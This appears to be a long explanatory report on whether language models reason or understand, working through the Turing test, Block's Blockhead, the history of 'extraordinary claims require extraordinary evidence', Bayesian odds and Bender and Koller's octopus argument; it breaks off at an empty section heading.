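# What Would Count as Extraordinary Evidence That a Language Model Thinks

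## What does it mean to say that a language model thinks?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers usually train the network further to answer questions and carry out tasks, rather than just continue the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models.

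During 2026, people used language models to settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal version of the proof fills 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so it can't show whether Claude thought its way to any part of it. Answering that question requires a more precise definition of "thinks".

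### How developers build these systems

Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the whole sequence for a model with about 375 billion parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives web text, computer code, mathematics and scientific writing, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The team trained the model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion from more carefully chosen material.

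Critics often say that a language model only predicts the next word. This accurately describes the model's task, but Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that this leaves open how the model performs the task. For example, a network can reduce its error on arithmetic problems by memorizing the sums it has seen or by learning to add.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes whole attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, links the spread of this method since 2024 to the fact that a program can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the correct one or by running tests on code. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its model for five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning.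 Each copy acted in a setting such as a sandbox (an isolated computer) or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the result. The team then merged the copies into one model. When only the outcome is scored, a sound derivation, a trick and a lucky guess earn the same reward if they end in the same answer, although some developers also score individual steps.

Much of this training goes into reasoning models, which are language models that write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Developers chose both names, and neither establishes whether the models think, since a chain of thought may not reflect what produced the answer.

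People rarely use the network by itself. A product may let the model search the web, run code, or submit a proof to a checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) defines a formal proof as a list of statements in which each statement B is either an axiom of logic or comes after two others, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list is mechanical and requires no understanding of what the theorem is about. A result reported as the work of "an AI" may therefore come from a network, a search engine, a checker and several mathematicians together, and anyone who claims that "it" thinks has to say which part they mean.

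### Four claims that share a word

Someone who says that a language model thinks may mean only that it replies as an intelligent person would. They may also mean that it reasons, which in the working sense used here is to reach a conclusion through steps that the conclusion causally depends on, by a procedure that carries over to new cases. Others mean that the model understands words, which the linguist Emily Bender takes to require a link between language and something outside it. Some mean that the model is conscious, so that it feels like something to be the model.

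This report uses "reasoning" in close to its ordinary sense. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. The definition used here is looser in that the conclusion can be wrong, since people often reason badly. It is stricter in that the steps must produce the conclusion, so an explanation composed afterwards to justify an answer does not count. The procedure must also still apply when the question changes.

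One of these claims can be true without the others. An actor with a physicist's lines can behave like a physicist for as long as the script lasts without understanding physics. Reasoning may also occur without awareness. Yetman notes that the internal maps and feature detectors of cognitive science are typically subconscious. This report is about reasoning and understanding. It uses behaviour as evidence for them and leaves out consciousness, because showing that a model reasons would not show whether it feels anything.

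### The output and the process

Suppose two programs receive the question "What is 17 times 23?" and both print 391. The first looks up the answer in a table of products that somebody typed in. The second multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340 and 17 by 3 to get 51, then adds the results.

"The answer 391 is correct" is an output claim. Dividing 391 by 17 confirms it for both programs, however they produced the answer. "The program multiplied" is a process claim, and it matters to anyone who has to rely on the program's next answer. It is true of the second program and false of the first, but the printed number can't be used to tell them apart.

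Asking a new question would help distinguish a system that looks up answers from one that calculates them. Yetman's example is a multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, which has no entry for 13 × 12, while a program that multiplies returns 156. Changing something inside the system would also help. Altering one entry in the table makes one answer wrong, whereas altering the step where the program adds partial products makes nearly all its answers wrong.

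### Rival explanations of a right answer

A language model could reach a right answer in more ways than looking it up in a table or multiplying. The simplest explanation is recall, meaning that the answer, or something very close to it, was in the training data. The data behind *K2-Horizon* include 4.46 terabytes of mathematical solutions, rewrites and dialogues, far more than any person could read. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions or answers appear in the training data.

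A shortcut is a pattern that lets a test-taker get right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. If a multiple-choice test offers 389, 391, 394 and 396 for 17 × 23, a student can find the answer just by noticing that 7 × 3 ends in 1. Yetman cites a real case, which McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 in an early language model called BERT. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on the rule of thumb that a sentence entails any other sentence built from its words.

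Another method is generate and check, which means producing many candidates and keeping those that pass a reliable test. A program that could divide but not multiply might find 17 × 23 by dividing each number from 1 upward by 17 until the result was 23. Success after 391 tries is little evidence of ability in whatever supplied the candidates. Proofs are harder to judge, because hardly any string of symbols is a valid proof of a given theorem. Even one valid proof in ten thousand attempts would need an explanation beyond the checker, which only removes the failures.

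People may also have supplied the decisive steps. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), who uses language models heavily, writes that they still need considerable supervision. Idrissi gives promising arguments to two or three other models, asks them to find errors, and then reads the arguments critically. Whoever chose the problem and rejected the bad attempts deserves some credit for a theorem produced this way.

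The last explanation is that the model follows a general procedure, whose steps would work equally well for numbers or lemmas it has never encountered. Of the five explanations, only this one amounts to reasoning in the working sense, though real cases mix them. For example, a schoolchild who works out 17 × 23 recalls that 7 × 3 is 21 and calculates the rest, which still counts as working out the answer.

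A single success seldom shows which of these explanations is right. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to fetch her children from school along a route she has never driven, and arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Failure would be just as hard to interpret, since she could own a perfect map and find every road closed. Yetman connects the example to an old distinction in linguistics between performance, which is what a system does, and competence, which is the underlying knowledge that explains it.

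### Turing's proposal to judge by conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) avoided the question of process by replacing "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a forecast, not the test's criterion.

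Turing defended the imitation game by pointing to how people treat one another. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this standard would leave nobody sure that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the dispute by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that examiners already use a version of his game, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do in Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. Told that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, the examiner points out that Christmas is one. A machine that merely played back a recorded sonnet could not answer such questions, so Turing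 addressed the problem of recall by letting the interrogator ask what nobody had prepared for.

Turing treated his test as one-sided. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail because it is so unlike a person. He was interested in what to say if a machine passed.

Language models now pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then pick out the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the person 73 per cent of the time. But the researchers had instructed the model to play a particular character. Without those instructions its rate fell to 36 per cent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an account of the study in its later published form, which involved nearly 500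 people and a 15-minute version of the test. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that spots keywords and answers with stock phrases, scored 23 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 21. GPT-4o is vastly more capable than ELIZA, so the test is measuring something other than the ability to reason. Bergen says it increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass, in Finnish. It also stresses that models in the earlier studies passed only with an elaborate prompt written by researchers, which is plainly human help, and that other versions of the test have given different results. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some people infer from the pass that models show signs of thinking, some accept the pass but deny that the models are intelligent, and others deny that any model has passed.

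### Block's table

Better judges and longer conversations might fix these faults. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that such fixes would not be enough. As a concession to Turing's side, he set aside the problem of gullible judges and supposed that everyone agreed on what makes a reply sensible. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

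Ned Block imagined a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, that holds a sensible conversation for an hour by searching a list. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. A large, well-funded team writes down all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point, and stores them in the machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It can continue like this for the full hour without one foolish reply. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block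 credited the machine with "the intelligence of a toaster", since all it does is search a list.

Block used the name psychologism for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He compared his machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the player is intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one kind of process but does not require any particular kind, so a thinker need not work as people do. Block imagined Martians who converse, trade and publish as humans do, but through quite different mechanisms, and thought it crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. An unfamiliar mechanism is therefore not enough reason to deny that a language model is intelligent.

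Nobody could build the machine. Block calculated that it would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences per hour. The observable universe holds something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts 10⁴⁰⁰ entries even for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000. Block suggested shrinking the table by using Basic English, which has 850 words, but 100-word conversations would still require about 10²⁹³ entries. Each additional word multiplies the size of the table, so slightly longer conversations would outgrow any improvement in storage. *Understanding AI* (2024), citing work by McDermott, concludes that a humanlike Blockhead is at best a logical possibility.

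Block's counterexample only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition, and one coherent counterexample refutes a definition however unlikely it is to exist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett responded by proposing that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an explosive growth of search. Block answered that Dennett had conceded his point by adding a condition on what happens inside the system.

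Behaviour therefore never proves thought, because no transcript entails that reasoning produced it. But evidence rarely entails what it supports, and the size of the lookup table that recall would require favours the view that models reason. The table would have to hold 10⁴⁰⁰ replies, which cannot fit in the 758 gigabytes taken up by the final parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model. When such a model responds sensibly across a range of questions that nobody could have listed in advance, it must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up each reply, so pure recall cannot explain all of its performance.

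How far this argument applies depends on the questions asked. No device can store every possible conversation, but a phone can store a published exam. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) makes this point about the false-belief task, a psychological test in which the subject has to predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. The table in Block's machine might contain the right responses. A method can also need less storage than a table without being reasoning. Block sketched a hybrid that combined a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, meant to do only as well as most people would. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts Blockhead's retrieval with flexible and efficient processing of the input, but many shortcuts, good and bad, fall between the two.

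Block could say what went on inside his machine because he had invented it. Nobody wrote the procedures inside a trained network. Turing foresaw this when he wanted to allow for machines whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. But researchers can examine the network's internals. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one change since the early debates is that they can now consider evidence about what a model encodes, and how it computes with that information, alongside the record of what it does.

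## What makes evidence extraordinary?

No record of a model's behaviour can prove that it reasons, so the dispute is about how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Critics often answer that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In a social-media thread about AI, Bender applied this maxim to claims that a system is "slightly conscious" or that it "can generalize, learn and comprehend". The maxim helps only if "extraordinary" has a definite meaning, and the people who made it famous gave the word different meanings.

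### From miracles to flying saucers

The maxim grew out of eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. In *Of Miracles* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". When a witness reports something rare, our experience that such witnesses usually tell the truth supports the report, and our experience that such things seldom happen counts against it. The stronger consideration prevails, but its force is reduced by that of the weaker. A miracle is the extreme case because, by definition, uniform experience counts against it. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

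The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), called an event extraordinary if it belongs to a class with very few members. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million balls is extraordinary, while drawing number 475,813 from a million numbered balls is just as improbable but seems ordinary, because nobody has put that number in a class of its own. Laplace wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the more it needs "strong proofs", because error or deceit by the witnesses becomes more probable by comparison.

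The modern wording comes from disputes about the paranormal. According to Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), Rinn, a critic of spirit mediums, told the New York Times in 1906 that "wonderful phenomena need wonderful evidence". The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof" in *On the Extraordinary* (1978). A year later, the astronomer Carl Sagan published the version with "evidence" in place of "proof" in his book *Broca's Brain*, while discussing levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids.

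Sagan never defined "extraordinary". In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, the geologist David Deming (2016) argues that people have used the lack of a definition to dismiss ideas outside the mainstream. One of his cases is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and cooled the climate. Sediments of that age contain glass spherules, extra iridium and signs of widespread fire, yet two critics called the hypothesis an extraordinary claim and warned that "spectacular stories" use up scientific credibility. Deming takes a stricter definition from Hume, under which a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict that specific claim. Ten million falling stones, for example, are not evidence against an aeroplane flying, because stones have no engines or wings. Extraordinary evidence, on this definition, is an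 extraordinarily large number of observations.

Deming is right that a claim can be new without being improbable, but his definition has two weaknesses. Hume himself asked for more than ordinary evidence in a case where no experience contradicted the claim. He described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince had never lived through a cold winter, so nothing he had seen ruled frost out, but Hume thought he "reasoned justly" in requiring very strong testimony.

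The other weakness is in how observations are counted. On Deming's reading, only a million and one observations of lead hanging in the air can outweigh a million of lead falling. A calculation by the mathematician Charles Babbage, which the philosopher Richard Swinburne summarised and the blog exapologist (2011) quotes, gives a very different result. Suppose a trillion people have died and none has returned. Eleven independent witnesses who tell the truth 99 times in 100 would still make it probable that the next person did return. Each witness's report is 99 times as probable if the person returned as if they didn't, and 99¹¹ is about 9 × 10²¹, far more than a trillion. Philosophers still argue over whether Hume made the counting mistake himself. John Earman called Hume's essay an "abject failure", partly for its account of probability, and Vanderburgh replied in the journal *Hume Studies*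 that the attack is almost entirely mistaken.

### Weighing evidence with odds

Babbage's calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a version in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. Let R be the claim that a model reasons, and E a piece of evidence, such as a passed test. Then:

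P(R given E) / P(not R given E) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(E given R) / P(E given not R)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds after considering the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, which are the odds before considering it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a sceptic gives the claim prior odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1 per cent. The model then passes a test that it would pass with probability 0.9 if it reasons and 0.3 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 99 and the probability rises to about 3 per cent. If the model would pass with probability only 0.01 without reasoning, the ratio is 90, the odds become 90 to 99, and the probability rises to about 48 per cent. Someone who started from even odds would reach about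 99 per cent on that same evidence.

| Prior odds | After a pass with ratio 3 (0.9 against 0.3) | After a pass with ratio 90 (0.9 against 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | about 3% | about 48% |
| 1 to 1 | 75% | about 99% |

Even a fairly high likelihood ratio can leave an improbable claim improbable. *Bayes' Theorem* illustrates this with Americans who died during 2000, who were about ten times as likely to be 75 or older as those who survived the year. Learning that a randomly chosen American was that old therefore multiplies the odds that they died that year by about ten, but the probability only rises from 0.9 per cent to about 8 per cent.

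In the table, a model that reasons has the same chance of passing either test. The second test is stronger evidence only because a model that doesn't reason would hardly ever pass it. So evidence is extraordinary when the rival explanations make it improbable. Laplace gave the example of a row of letters that spells "Constantinople". He wrote that this order is no less possible than any other, but because people use the word, it is far more probable that somebody arranged the letters than that they fell into place by chance.

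How astonishing evidence is does not determine how strong it is. Hume thought astonishment could mislead people, because they enjoy wonder and will sometimes accept an absurd report more readily than a mildly unusual one. A language model's poem may move its reader and still be weak evidence of reasoning, if the model could have assembled it from familiar patterns. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is unlikely to move anyone, but a network that does it reliably without a calculator cannot be relying on memorized answers, because there are nearly 10²⁴ such pairs.

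Ruling out recall is not enough, because "not R" also includes shortcuts and human help. The probability of the evidence given "not R" is an average of its probabilities under these rivals, weighted by how plausible each rival is. Suppose recall and one particular shortcut are the only rivals and are equally plausible. If researchers write a new question on which recall would succeed with probability 0.01 but the shortcut with probability 0.59, the average is 0.30 and the likelihood ratio is still 3. The ratio reaches 90 only if the shortcut's probability of success also falls to 0.01. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the central idea of Bayesian reasoning is that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and that even an implausible hypothesis becomes very probable if every credible competitor becomes very unlikely by comparison.

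### Why ten successes may count as one

A likelihood ratio of 3 looks weak, but the ratios of independent results multiply. Ten such results would multiply the sceptic's odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise the probability from 1 per cent to 99.8 per cent. Ten problems of the same kind may not give independent results, so they don't necessarily count as ten pieces of evidence.

The ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. Whether the model reasons or not, one success must not change the probability of the next. Successes of one kind usually fail this condition because they have a common cause. Suppose 0.3 is the probability that all ten problems and their answers were in the training data, so a model that can only recall will get all ten right or none. Suppose also that a model that reasons has a 0.9 probability of having mastered this kind of problem,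 and that it too will get all ten right or none. The first success has a ratio of 3, but the other nine each have a ratio of 1 because they are certain under both hypotheses after the first, so the sceptic stays at 3 per cent.

Laplace similarly noticed that testimony weakens as it is passed on. If a story passes through twenty people, each reliable nine times in ten, the probability that it survives is 0.9²⁰, or less than one in eight. He compared the loss to light dimming as it passes through several panes of glass. Babbage's eleven witnesses are powerful because their errors are independent. Eleven people who all heard the story from one neighbour provide about as much evidence as the neighbour alone, and fifty news reports of one company's announcement provide about as much as the announcement itself.

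A second test strengthens the case when it rules out an explanation that the first left open. If the first test's ten problems might have leaked into the training data, an eleventh from the same set adds almost nothing, but one that researchers wrote after training ended could add a good deal.

### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

Truzzi separated extraordinary events from extraordinary explanations. A high score in a telepathy experiment is an event, and telepathy is one explanation of it. He advised investigators to establish the event first, then try ordinary explanations, and turn to extraordinary ones only when those fail. Even then, they would have to weigh telepathy against other extraordinary explanations, such as demonic possession.

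A language model's output is an event that we can try to explain by the process that produced it. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so if a model produced one, nobody would need to doubt the event because it was astonishing. People could still dispute whether reasoning explained it, and whether that explanation was extraordinary.

To decide whether a claim is extraordinary, Truzzi proposed comparing it with what established theory leads scientists to expect. He warned against relying on how strange the claim sounds. He complained that many scientists found the Loch Ness monster harder to believe in than telepathy. An unknown lake animal would change little in zoology, whereas telepathy would force psychologists to rethink their subject.

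By that measure, claims about language models vary widely. A machine that reaches conclusions by steps that carry over to new cases would contradict nothing in computer science, because an ordinary multiplication program already does this. The open question is whether training on text produces such procedures, and how widely they apply. Consciousness has no settled theory to measure claims against. Bender's thread put "generalize" and "comprehend" alongside "slightly conscious", but evidence that settles whether a model generalizes could leave the other two questions open. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly separates three claims about models that predict and explain decisions: that the model predicts the choice correctly, that it gives an intelligible account of the choice, and that the account tracks why the choice occurred. Each claim requires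 more evidence than the one before.

#### The case for a low prior

One argument for starting with low odds that a language model thinks is based on its training task. In lecture slides for linguists, Bender (2024) describes a language model as a model of "the distribution of word forms in text", meaning which words occur where. On this view, the training never supplies reasoning. Bender told TIME that anyone who thinks a machine-learning system will learn things missing from its training data is "expecting magic".

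Another argument is that people have raised false alarms before. The best-known one concerns ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, and applied a rule for rearranging the words around it. Given "I am very unhappy these days", it could discard "I am", put "How long have you been" in front of the rest, and print the result as a question. When it found no keyword, it used a stock remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

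ELIZA is a reason to lower two terms in Bayes' rule, the prior odds and the likelihood ratio. It lowers the prior odds because it is one of many programs that people wrongly credited with understanding. It lowers the likelihood ratio because it shows that a program with no understanding can hold a moving conversation, which makes such a conversation more probable under "not R". The effect on the prior odds is less secure, because ELIZA followed rules that Weizenbaum wrote by hand, and a network with hundreds of billions of parameters adjusted by training may resemble it very little.

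#### The case against a low prior

The opposing argument starts from the same training task. To predict text well, a network has to be right about many cases it has never seen, and a general procedure may be the simplest way to do so. A table of sums for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries, while the method children learn needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Training with a reward for correct answers also favors general procedures whenever the problems are too varied to memorize. If this is right, training tends to produce reasoning, and finding it would not be very surprising.

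There is evidence that a network can learn a rule from examples even when its training set never states the rule. *against llm reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites small networks that researchers trained on binary addition and on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Some of them learned fully general algorithms. The essay also cites 2022 work in which Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a Google language model further on technical documents, after which it solved about half the problems in a hard collection called MATH. That score is modest now, but the addition networks still matter because they counter the charge that learning a rule this way would be magic.

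It is less certain that a network will find a sound procedure in a given case. Training favours whatever reduces error, and a shortcut that works on most of the data can be easier to learn, as it was for BERT. Addition is also unusually simple, because one short rule covers it. The arguments against a low prior therefore remove the main reason to think reasoning is nearly impossible, but they do not show that it is common. Odds of 1 to 99 look hard to defend on the training task alone, but odds of 1 to 1 cannot be derived from these arguments either.

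People can make progress without agreeing on the prior. *Bayes' Theorem* notes that those who disagree about a hypothesis can often agree on how strongly it predicts the data, particularly when scientists have designed the experiment with that in mind. Their priors matter most while the evidence is weak, and strong evidence brings their conclusions closer together. Two independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 90, would take the sceptic from 1 per cent to about 99, and four would take someone who began at one in a million past 98 per cent.

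### Who has to prove what?

In her thread, Bender anticipated a demand that she prove artificial general intelligence does not exist, and replied that the burden of proof lies with those who make the extraordinary claims. This is a sensible rule of debate, since otherwise anyone could assert anything and leave others to refute it. But the philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry observe that in disputes over pseudoscience, both sides often throw the burden at each other as "little more than a rhetorical move". The side that bears the burden may also control the evidence. Developers keep training data and transcripts private, which is one reason Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, holds that claims of reasoning are not yet refutable.

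Truzzi thought that many critics of the paranormal had misunderstood the rule. In a 1987 editorial for his journal, Zetetic Scholar, he agreed that the burden of proof falls on the claimant and grows with the claim. A sceptic who says only "not proved" has nothing to prove, but a critic who says that the result came from cheating has also made a claim, and must show that cheating could have produced the result and probably did. Finding an opportunity to cheat makes an experiment less convincing, but it doesn't disprove the experimenters' claim.

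The same holds for contamination. If a problem might have been in the training data, the model is more likely to have answered it correctly without reasoning, so a right answer is weaker evidence of reasoning. But a critic who claims that the model did copy its answer needs to find the original or show in some other way that copying is the likely explanation. "It is only matching patterns" is also a claim about how the model produced its answer, and a right answer alone supports it no better than it supports "it reasons".

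In statistics, the burden of proof takes the form of a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers keep unless the data would be improbable if it were true. "Improbable" often means a probability of less than 5 per cent. Researchers who study language models usually choose "no reasoning" as the null, much as psychologists who follow Morgan's canon prefer the simplest mental capacity that would explain an animal's behaviour. This choice is a policy of risking a failure to detect reasoning rather than risking a false claim that a model reasons.

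Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that Bayesian decision theory can make the burden of proof more rigorous by taking into account the harm each mistake would do. If wrongly crediting a model with reasoning is nine times as harmful as wrongly denying it, one should act on the claim only when its probability exceeds 90 per cent. A hospital that wants to rely on a model's diagnoses in unfamiliar cases might set the bar that high. For a security team deciding whether a model could get round a safeguard, the harms are reversed, so the team should act once the probability exceeds 10 per cent, and it can place the burden of proof on the opposite side from the hospital even if they hold the same belief about the model.

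If a test fails to reject the null hypothesis that a model does not reason, the hypothesis may still be false. A model that reasons may fail because the wording is confusing or because the problem requires knowledge it lacks. Suppose a test detects reasoning in 40 per cent of the models that reason and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of those that do not. A model that reasons then has a 60 per cent chance of failing, compared with 95 per cent for a model that does not reason. The likelihood ratio for a failure is about 0.63, which lowers the probability that the model reasons only from 50 to 39 per cent. If the test instead detected reasoning 95 per cent of the time, a failure would lower that probability to 5 per cent.

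## What standard do Emily Bender and other critics set?

Bender placed the burden of proof on people who say that language models understand. In March 2025 she publicly debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had led a 2023 paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), an account by the debate's host, the Computer History Museum, she called it an extraordinary claim to say that these models understand. She said the claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody should hide the data that would help to verify it. She also argued that putting text into a model and getting text out only tests how closely the model fits its training data, even if it looks like a test of reasoning.

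If Bender is right, a model's written answers could never be strong evidence that it thinks, however good they were. Her view is based on a theory of meaning she had set out five years earlier with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University.

### Meaning as a link to something outside language

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to papers and news stories that described models such as BERT as understanding language. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They distinguished form from meaning. Form is whatever part of language people can observe, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something that is not language. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, which are the purposes people have when they speak, then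 the meaning relation M is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Each pair (e, i) consists of an expression e and an intent i that the expression can evoke. Understanding e means recovering i from it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window in the world that the speaker and listener share. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as a bank account or a computer's file system.

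Words alone rarely settle the intent. A listener first uses knowledge of the language to work out an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it, and then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker to work out the intent. Bender and Koller borrow the example "Never ask two China trips to the same party", in which the listener has to realise that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China. Bender's lecture slides, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), use a conversation about the weather. One person, wondering whether to take an umbrella, asks if it is raining, and the other answers "Yes". The first person concludes, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," and the other replies, "I didn't say that."

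This definition of understanding differs from this report's working definition of reasoning. A program that multiplies reaches its answers through steps that also work for new numbers, but it doesn't recover anyone's intent. So a language model might reason even if Bender and Koller are right about understanding.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller argued for their view with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then O cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

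O manages small talk well, because it only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may find this reply sensible, but only because A assumes that somebody meant something by it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has no idea what to say, and A would discover the deception if the bear did not kill A first.

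The argument behind the story has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. Understanding an expression is recovering the intent behind it.
3. A language model learns only from the task of predicting strings, so it receives only form.
4. Form by itself does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the meaning relation.
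5. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that form carries too little information, since the earlier premises are definitions or follow from how they define a language model. The octopus illustrates this claim but doesn't prove it, and they support it with two narrower cases. In the first, developers train a model on every Java program on the code-sharing site GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run, and then ask it to run one. In the second, developers train it on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then ask how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are "patently unfair", and their point is that the data lack what would make the tests fair.

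Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that specify what a program should return for a given input. They conceded that a learner might learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. This condition looks too strong. Unit tests are text, and a network that works out what a program returns will predict that text better than one that doesn't, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. The web is full of similar records, such as worked sums and logs of commands with their results. How much a network learns from them is a question for experiment, but the paper's abstract presents its conclusion as known "a priori".

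They also argued that even a vast amount of text would not be enough, because people keep forming new intents and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But memorizing is not the only alternative to grasping meaning. A finite procedure can cover infinitely many cases, as the method for adding numbers does.

Their evidence about children is also less decisive than it seems. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Television connects words with pictures of things, so these children were missing interaction rather than a view of the world. And studies of what human children need don't show what a network could extract from trillions of words.

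#### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle described a related thought experiment in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common objection is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that the person could memorize the rulebook and still not know what any of the words meant.

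Searle assumed that the room's answers are perfect, so no conversation could show that it lacks understanding. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its words to the world. They also accepted that photographs or interaction could supply some of the missing connection, whereas Searle thought that a camera would just send the person in the room more symbols. Their argument is therefore easier to test than Searle's, since an octopus that gave good advice about the bear would count against theirs but not his.

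### The parrot and the reader

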